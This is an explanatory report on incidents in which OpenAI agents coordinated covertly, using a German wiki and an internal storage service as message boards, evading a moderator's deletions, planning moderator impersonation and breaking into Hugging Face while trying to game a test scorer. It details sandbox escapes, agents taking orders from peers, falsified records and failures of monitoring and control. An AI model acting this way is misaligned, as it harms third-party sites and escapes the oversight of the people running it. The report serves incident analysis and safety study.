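| More than 15,000 | Edits on DSEwiki, as first reported by Reuters |
| 14,666 | Edits in the data the researchers published |
| 13,403 | Edits in that data on DSEwiki alone |

The published data is smaller, probably because the researchers left some of it out. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the researchers released a redacted version because the original server logs exposed visitors' internet addresses.

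Accounts of how long the activity lasted also vary. The agents tested a page on another wiki on 11 May, began posting to DSEwiki on 24 May, and made their last edits on 2 July. That is nearly six weeks on DSEwiki and over seven weeks in all, which some reports rounded up to two months. Most of the activity came in a much shorter period, with about 13,000 of the edits made in the week from 16 June, according to Willison's timeline.

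Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. The messages carried 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several. About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can sign with any name on the wiki. The server logs gave the researchers better evidence, because much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, where OpenAI sometimes runs its software. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own.

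### What the agents did when a moderator deleted their pages

A moderator noticed the strange pages on 2 June and began removing them. According to Cornelißen, the moderator worked by hand every evening for weeks and deleted up to about 100 pages a day, while the agents were adding about 400. The agents created about 4,584 pages in all, compared with the 2,640 that people had written in 25 years. Agents also replaced the wiki's home page with lists of links nine times, and somebody restored it each time.

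On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning with the name of a backup page that would come last in that order, and agents began making more such copies. Only one agent had to work out what the moderator was doing, because the others could act on the warning once they read it. Deleting a page removed some of what the group remembered, but the agents could write it again.

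Some of the posts discussed how to impersonate the wiki's moderators. This threatened the site more than the extra pages did, because a wiki with open editing relies on a few people whose decisions others accept. An agent posing as a moderator could have restored deleted pages or posted a notice that the clean-up was over. People and agents would then have had little reason to believe a notice from the real moderator. The researchers had only the posts as evidence, so they could not always tell what the agents did next.

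Other posts discussed planting code in the wiki's pages that would run in visitors' browsers. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this.

People also disagree about whether the group's behaviour is evidence of larger dangers. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge University, told Reuters that the greatest threat from advanced AI may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that agents with their own ways of communicating could more easily develop misaligned goals. The agents on DSEwiki formed a group that nobody had planned, and it resisted a person who tried to clean up after it. But the published messages mostly concern the task OpenAI had set, which the agents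 were trying to finish by cheating. The messages are better evidence that agents will coordinate when it helps their scores than that a group will adopt its own goals.

### Who could have stopped it

The power to intervene was divided very differently on the two sites:

| Party | Moltbook | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Could repair the database or close the site | Could delete pages or require passwords |
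| Agent owner | About 17,000 people, who could each stop only their own agents | OpenAI, which could stop all the agents |
| Model developer | Several companies, which could train their models to resist hostile posts | OpenAI, which could also change the test and the training |

Moltbook's maintainer acted within hours of hearing about the fault, and only he could have repaired it. Owners could disconnect their agents from the site but could not see that someone had rewritten a post. The model developers could have seen at most their own models' side of the conversations.

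The people who ran DSEwiki were the first to know about the problem but had the least power over its cause. They could see a flood of pages but had no sure way to learn who was behind it. Leitner began requiring a password for editing on 4 September, two months after the last burst of activity. Requiring one in June would probably have protected DSEwiki, but it would have ended the openness the site had kept for 25 years. The agents might also have gone elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered.

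These sites included a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times, and text-sharing pages where they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa (Fortune, 2026). Reuters asked the owners of several such sites for comment and got no reply. Some of them may not have known that agents had been there, since the owner of a small site can hardly be expected to watch pages that nobody has visited for years.

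OpenAI owned the agents and had developed their model, so only it could see their tasks and reasoning and stop them all at once. Unlike the decentralised group on Moltbook, the agents on DSEwiki were all under one company's authority, but they communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not provided and, at least at first, probably wasn't watching.

OpenAI has not said when it found out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If that is why activity fell to zero on 22 June, someone at OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did. The activity could also have stopped because a test ended on schedule. Either way, the agents returned on 1 July, which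 suggests that OpenAI had not fully closed the route to the wiki.

According to Seetharaman and Satter's sources, OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from a July break-in by other OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those agents had used a message board inside OpenAI's systems. The sources also said that some investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that OpenAI had not answered, although a footnote in OpenAI's reply mentioned earlier activity in May.

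On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to "several internet sites", in a statement published by Engadget in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI called this a case of misalignment and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Twelve days later it disclosed six more incidents under its own new framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

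The next case was still discovered by an outsider, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). On 5 October it reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia has staff to investigate unusual traffic, while DSEwiki had a moderator who deleted pages in the evenings.

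No US law required OpenAI to disclose the DSEwiki incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. A report to a regulator would not by itself have told Leitner whose agents were filling his wiki or whom to ask to stop them.

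## How 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents formed a group

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone broke into Hugging Face. Each agent had its own task in a security test and no approved way to contact the others. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a service for downloading software, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Neither of the two main investigations found an outside attacker behind it.

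Both investigations appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's own was the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The chief scientist of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Notes left for strangers

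OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, often without internet access. Agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal storage service. Many agents used the same login. Artifactory was therefore one of the few places that agents in separate sandboxes could all reach, and they could leave things there.

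On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally set it an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, leaving a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note asking anyone who read it to upload the file, although it doubted that this would work.

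Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them let them do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, drawing partly on what they had read in the notes. OpenAI agents had begun posting on DSEwiki on 24 May.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The activity continued, and on 26 June agents taking a security test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network.

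The staff investigating the 27 June alert traced it to ExploitGym. According to the technical report, they also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed. Responders investigated the outage on 5 July and found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. Rebuilding Artifactory had the side effect of wiping the message board. The security tests resumed on 7 July.

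OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. The staff who handled the June alert had already identified the board, but that knowledge did not reach those leaders. The responders treated the episode as a break-in and repaired the flaw behind it. OpenAI made a similar mistake about the later attack, which it first understood mainly as a security issue, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

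The repairs also didn't change the agents' habits. The model behind most of the later activity had been partly trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. As with DSEwiki, deleting the messages could not remove anything the model had learned.

### The board of 8 July

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to work for days. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

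One agent running on the research model had an impossible task. The program threw away the output of the faulty code, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. After about seven hours of exploring what it could do in Artifactory, the agent realised that other agents could see the names of folders it created there. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a short request for ideas.

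The technical report dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 that day. That entry was probably one of the same agent's earlier test folders, which would fit the seven-hour gap. A smaller board had appeared elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours before the request, but the agent that made the request did not know about it.

Replies came quickly because agents with impossible tasks tended to search Artifactory for a way to cheat and found the messages there. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. The agent that had started the board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, not realising that they were responding to its request.

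| Time after the first message | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days (end of 13 July) | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

Wijk and colleagues excluded files from the first two counts. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the board did not grow only because word spread among agents already running. Even at the end, the board's members were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

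About half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. On the first evening, agents mostly asked each other for help. Some with identical tasks formed teams to solve them, even though the rules required each agent to work alone. Within two days, most of the traffic was about ways to trick the test's scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed.

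### A problem that every task had in common

Agents with different tasks would normally have little to gain from working together, because a way to break into one program rarely helps with another. But within hours of the first message, the board's members had a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it, which gave them a shared problem.

Some agents had used their internet access to read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag as well as whether the flag was right. An agent with an impossible task could not pass such a check honestly, but a single method of fooling the scorer would help every agent on the board.

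The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out, and some had had the right one for days. OpenAI notes that the agents attacked Hugging Face "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### From a request for passwords to an attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset with records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning an agent found 14 working user credentials that people had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Other agents spent the day asking for access to private datasets. Hugging Face turned some of these agents away as bots.

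At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got one of Hugging Face's servers to return data it should have kept private. A second agent repeated the attack successfully and posted instructions. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in activity against Hugging Face. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%, and the most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. By then, most of the board's messages were about the attack.

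The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The total of about 700 attackers also includes agents that arrived later, and is a little over half of the 1,200 that ever used the board. Wijk and colleagues counted an agent as taking part if it did anything clearly meant to help, such as searching the web for exposed credentials, and some may have helped only briefly. The number that broke into a server themselves would be much lower.

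The agents still did serious damage. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They did not find what they needed to fool the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

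Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion driven entirely by an autonomous agent system, but did not identify whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

Meanwhile, agents had returned to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, and unusual activity involving Artifactory set off an alert. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, nearly two weeks after the first message on the board.

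### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave in its written reasoning. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
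| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When the AI agents picked one main reason for each attacker, they concluded that about 60% of attackers wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other attempts. These motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had judged that attempt. Many attackers had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, but they hoped to find something useful and report it to the board.

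Few of the agents that joined believed OpenAI had authorised the attack. Agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided to continue, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. A search of all the records found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

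The table suggests that persuasion played a smaller part in spreading the attack than the jump from 20% to 90% implies. Most of the agents ran on the same model, believed they faced the same obstacle and read the same news at about the same time. They could have made the same decision independently, just as people with the same complaint might all apply for a refund once one of them gets one. The mind viruses described earlier had to persuade agents to adopt a new goal, whereas the agents on the board already had a goal and saw one success that made a new way of achieving it seem possible.

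But peer influence probably added to this. Agents that arrived after the attack had started joined very quickly, and some cited the group as a reason. Neither investigation tested how many would have joined if they had read about the successful break-in without seeing hundreds of others take part.

### Impossible tasks

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had given a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is the strongest evidence about why these particular agents formed a group.

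A task that no model has solved may still be possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had found some of the flags another way.

The effect of task difficulty is also hard to separate from the effect of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the more reasoning they did. An agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop, while one with an impossible task may search for days and so is far more likely to come across the messages. Some of the 47-fold difference probably reflects this extra time, so shorter time limits might have kept many agents off the board even if the impossible tasks had stayed in the test.

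Impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why so many of them thought of asking each other for help and then spent days giving it. When OpenAI's models cheat, they usually find an answer on a public website or in older versions of a program, without involving other agents.

### Training to work together

OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents, using a tool that lets them exchange messages. It believes the research model learned from this that contacting other agents pays off even when the tool is missing. In past training records, OpenAI found rare cases of agents leaving each other messages in places not meant for messages. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data,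 rose sharply.

Training also rewarded other kinds of rule-breaking. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating like this and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training. An agent that had learned to look for weaknesses in its surroundings would be more likely to explore Artifactory, and so to find the board.

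The difference between the two models somewhat supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the records of agents that used the board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol agents on the board were therefore roughly half as likely to join the attack as agents running on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent and collaborative. These figures are rough, and Sol agents may have arrived at different times or had smaller budgets. But some Sol agents did join, and OpenAI sells Sol, so an unusual prototype can't be the whole explanation.

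Two boards appearing within hours of each other would also be expected if the model had learned to look for other agents, but it could equally have happened because thousands of agents were stuck at the same storage service. To decide between these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without teamwork and give it the same test, which it has not reported doing. The outside investigators could not study the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident.

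### Requests treated as orders

Agents on the board received questions, requests and assignments from one another. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why. If the agents did treat the messages as instructions, their misplaced trust was similar to that in the ServiceNow attack, where an agent acted on a stranger's text as though its own user had written it. On the board, however, the messages came from other copies of the same models, which did not intend to harm the agents that obeyed them.

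OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. In OpenAI's example, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that its task did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

Such requests probably explain what agents did after joining better than why they joined. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Yet agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes when they were running out of time. Few seem to have tried to benefit from the board without contributing to it. Some stopped considering their own tasks and looked for access or information that might be useful to the group, although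 agents generally preferred work that also helped with their own tasks.

The software or instructions that OpenAI gave its agents also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily agents taking ExploitGym would attack systems outside their task. In early results, agents with the software and standing instructions from Codex showed less than 1% as much of this tendency as agents with the plainer instructions used for research models. This is the only explanation here that OpenAI has backed with an experiment. But the experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it's unclear which made the difference. An agent that behaves well alone might also behave differently after reading that hundreds of its peers had already broken in.

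### How reliable the account is

Evidence from both companies supports the basic facts. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and the credentials matched. The message counts come from a copy of the board that OpenAI saved on 20 July. To check whether OpenAI had given them records of all the agents involved, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent whose record they had. They were right to ask for more records than the earlier selection of about 285, which had covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

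The account of what the agents were thinking is much less certain. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and far too little time to read them. They left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credit from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to notice. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

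Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators warn that their account may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or make them seem better organised than they were. Because Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately, although they found no case of this.

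The table of reasons is especially uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. The gap between the 97 agents interested in the scorer and the 21 interested in helping others is probably too large to come from scattered errors. It could still be misleading if Sol consistently overlooked one kind of motive, or if the agents did not write down everything that influenced them.

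Most of the records are missing a little activity, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The investigators also had to estimate when most actions happened. Where they could check their estimates against a known time, half were within 12 seconds, but a few were off by hours. These errors would hardly affect the overall rise in participation, but they could change the order in which particular agents appear to have joined.

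OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment beyond the free credit. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

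Their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The account of the notes in May, the response to the June alert and the effects of training therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's technical report presents the incident as a rare combination of circumstances, and OpenAI had reason to present it that way. But agents had already built one message board in May, and they built another within three days of losing it.

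## How the OpenAI agents governed themselves

OpenAI had never meant the message board to exist, so it had put nobody in charge of it. Within about 14 hours of the first message, one agent had handed out 31 assignments to others. By the fifth day, agents had ways to claim work, block each other's plans and prove who had sent an order. Most of this account comes from the AI-assisted investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

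### The agent that inherited the founder's notes

The board's founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after the founder's first message, another agent with the same task arrived and asked for the founder's notes. This agent appears in the published account as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. The newcomer had a much larger budget left, so the founder decided to hand over its research and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects.

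PHASEONE[big] therefore started with knowledge that other newcomers had to gather from a board of about 2,000 messages, and it would run long enough to use the results. It saw that agents were duplicating work and reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything itself. It told agents which approaches to try, named owners for projects and asked for reports. This is much like what an orchestrator does, except that no software made the other agents obey.

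While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had dropped to about 5% by 11 July. These estimates are rough because Wijk and colleagues had to compare two counts made in different ways. PHASEONE[big] also influenced agents it had never contacted, since those that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

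The founder also passed on the board's mistaken belief that the scorer checked how an agent had obtained its flag. Most of the projects PHASEONE[big] organised were therefore attempts to get past a check that didn't exist. No agent could easily discover this, because submitting an answer ended its run.

Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411, the first to run its own commands on one of the company's servers, quickly became a main coordinator and assigned agents to different parts of the attack. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might host the programs the agents had to break into. It seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection. An agent gained authority on the board by having something the others wanted, and could lose that authority as soon as another agent had something better.

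### HOLD, VETO and the owner who fell silent

The agents shared storage, hacked computers and stolen logins, so one could easily ruin another's work. To prevent this, they developed a few conventions. They called the agent responsible for a file or project its *owner*. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to end what they were doing, VETO to block a proposal and GO to give permission. These messages, together with plans, claims of ownership and confirmations, made up about 5% of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify.

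Conventions spread because agents copied them. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main board too crowded and apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time others replied. When a third agent set up a mailbox later that day, a fourth looked at it and made its own within about seven minutes.

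The rules of ownership worked well in one case, where agents trying to rig a test coordinated much as a careful team of engineers might. They had built an easier version of a program that agents had to break into, and had stored it in Artifactory in the hope that the test would load it. Only the copy's owner, B, was supposed to write to that location. The copy disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had its own copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled that another agent had once waited for a set time before making a similar emergency replacement. It followed this precedent by announcing a countdown, and uploaded its copy after nobody vetoed the change. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold back its own changes.

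A veto was less useful when the agent that wanted to act also set the deadline. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Agents had to check the board to see new messages, so it's unsurprising that nobody answered in time. The agent took the silence as consent and proceeded. D had also treated silence as consent, but it was restoring a file that its team already wanted there.

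In another case, a veto protected someone outside the group. An agent working inside a hacked computer found a login for an email account. It considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent that went by 38148C vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent was apparently the same one that helped break into Hugging Face by finding the credentials and the first way to extract private data from the company's servers.

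Nobody could enforce these rules. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face, they reasoned that they should respect its request and wait for a GO. But another agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and called whoever did it reckless or malign. In an example from OpenAI, agents complained that a peer's programs kept blocking their work and that the peer had ignored their requests to pause.

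The conventions settled disputes between agents better than they protected anyone else. One agent with credentials for a cloud service noted that no HOLD covered them and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The agent that had paused before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face resumed when a peer wrote GO. Both agents treated the board as able to grant permission, although no agent on it had the right to authorise such actions.

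### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Only an agent willing to risk failing its own task could answer some of the questions on the board. The scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so to learn how it worked, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board. A mistake in that program might interrupt the scoring. Other agents shut down the program their task required them to break into, to see whether the test would replace it with an easier version. If the test didn't replace it, they had no way to get the original back.

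PHASEONE[big] assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers for such experiments, mainly among agents with little budget left. Recruiters often argued that the volunteer was already "poisoned", meaning that it had seen the flag that the board had worked out for its task. The agents believed that the scorer would find the flag in a poisoned agent's record and fail the agent whatever it did afterwards, so it seemed to have nothing to lose by volunteering.

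One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to the group mattered more. It apparently went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain. Another agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run immediately. It agreed because its own chances were "maybe already near zero".

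Other agents were more careful about consent. One approved an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", meaning it would have no way to recover. An agent that had volunteered to try to force its computer to restart announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everybody not to repeat the test. On another occasion, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, probably because of a risky experiment with the software that carried out their commands.

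These sacrifices gained the group little. More than a dozen agents had apparently offered to help one volunteer, but the volunteer's program revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Agent 49903, which had proposed these reporting programs, deleted its own a few minutes before submitting its answer because it had decided that the risk to its task was too great.

Agents often described such help as altruism, and some had nothing to gain from the results. But an agent that expects to fail thinks it has little to lose by helping, and these agents were wrong to expect failure. The group therefore persuaded some of its members to give up a passing score because of a rule that OpenAI wasn't applying.

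### What a signature proved

A name on the board was just text the sender had typed. Wijk and colleagues found that a name usually belonged to one agent, but nothing prevented others from using it. Some names were also easy to confuse. For example, agents working on the same task might call themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. A different agent had worried that somebody might do this deliberately. Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23 announced that future GO messages would need a cryptographic signature.

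To sign messages, an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to produce a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

A valid signature on the board proved that the message came from whoever had posted the matching public key, and that nobody had altered it. But an impostor could have been the first to post a key under a name another agent was already using, because the board had no earlier record of who owned each name.

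A signature also did not prove that the sender had the right to give orders. CDA23 was helping to coordinate a new attack on Artifactory that day, so a correctly signed GO could be a genuine instruction to break into OpenAI's own systems. Signed AgentCards likewise do not prove that an agent has the right to give orders.

By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, all within about two and a quarter hours, and had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of them. Some agents checked signatures before they acted. Another saw a message that seemed to be signed by an agent called FreshX, considered verifying the signature, and ran the script it had been considering without doing so. It then told the board that it had acted on signed authorisation. Anyone can add a string of characters that looks like a signature, so an unchecked signature offers no protection and can make a false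 order more convincing.

### Why no agent alerted a person

Wijk and colleagues found that three to six of the agents whose records they searched, less than half a percent, considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

One agent noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Others saw no obvious way to report what they found and didn't look for one. One noted that it had no user to notify. Some treated the board itself as the proper authority. After finding a private key in a log, one agent asked the board to urgently contain the exposure, although another agent on the board had probably put the key there.

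Agents that objected to the attack could also leave. OpenAI quotes two that read about it on the board, recognised it as hacking or as unethical, and decided not to take part. It says some other agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI's staff did not learn from any of this that an attack was under way.

The search may have missed some cases, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall finding. The search also doesn't show what agents would have done if they had had an easy way to report. OpenAI could test this by giving agents a reporting tool and an impossible task, then letting them find a board like this one.

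### When the coordinators stopped

Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. All 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then, but this timing doesn't establish that the attack faded because it had lost its leaders.

But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. Those that remained had less reason to continue, because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. New coordinators also emerged. CDA23 was directing other agents by 13 July, when the group regained administrator access to Artifactory. To measure how much the coordinators mattered, someone would have to stop only them.

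### OpenAI's remedies and its critics

OpenAI's planned remedies are meant to make such groups harder to form, quicker to detect and less attractive to join. According to OpenAI's technical report, high-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the agents' research system and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services. These changes take away the agents' meeting place, but the agents had also exchanged files through outside services, so limiting internet access matters just as much.

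OpenAI now requires AI monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since staff had seen agents using a message board in May and June and let them continue. The 30-minute rule addresses this failure more directly, as do OpenAI's plans to define when staff must report unauthorised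 contact between agents, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

In training, OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training needs some care, because an agent that ignored all its peers would also have ignored the veto on the email. It might be safer to teach agents that a peer can stop an action by objecting but can never authorise one. A hostile agent could still exploit this rule to block useful work, but that would usually do less harm than a false GO.

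OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models while it improved security and monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* left open whether the changes would prevent another such incident. When OpenAI published its findings in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the earlier monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test. It describes real-time or near-real-time monitoring as critical to preventing another breach, which might hit a bank or a hospital. OpenAI largely accepts this criticism in its remedies.

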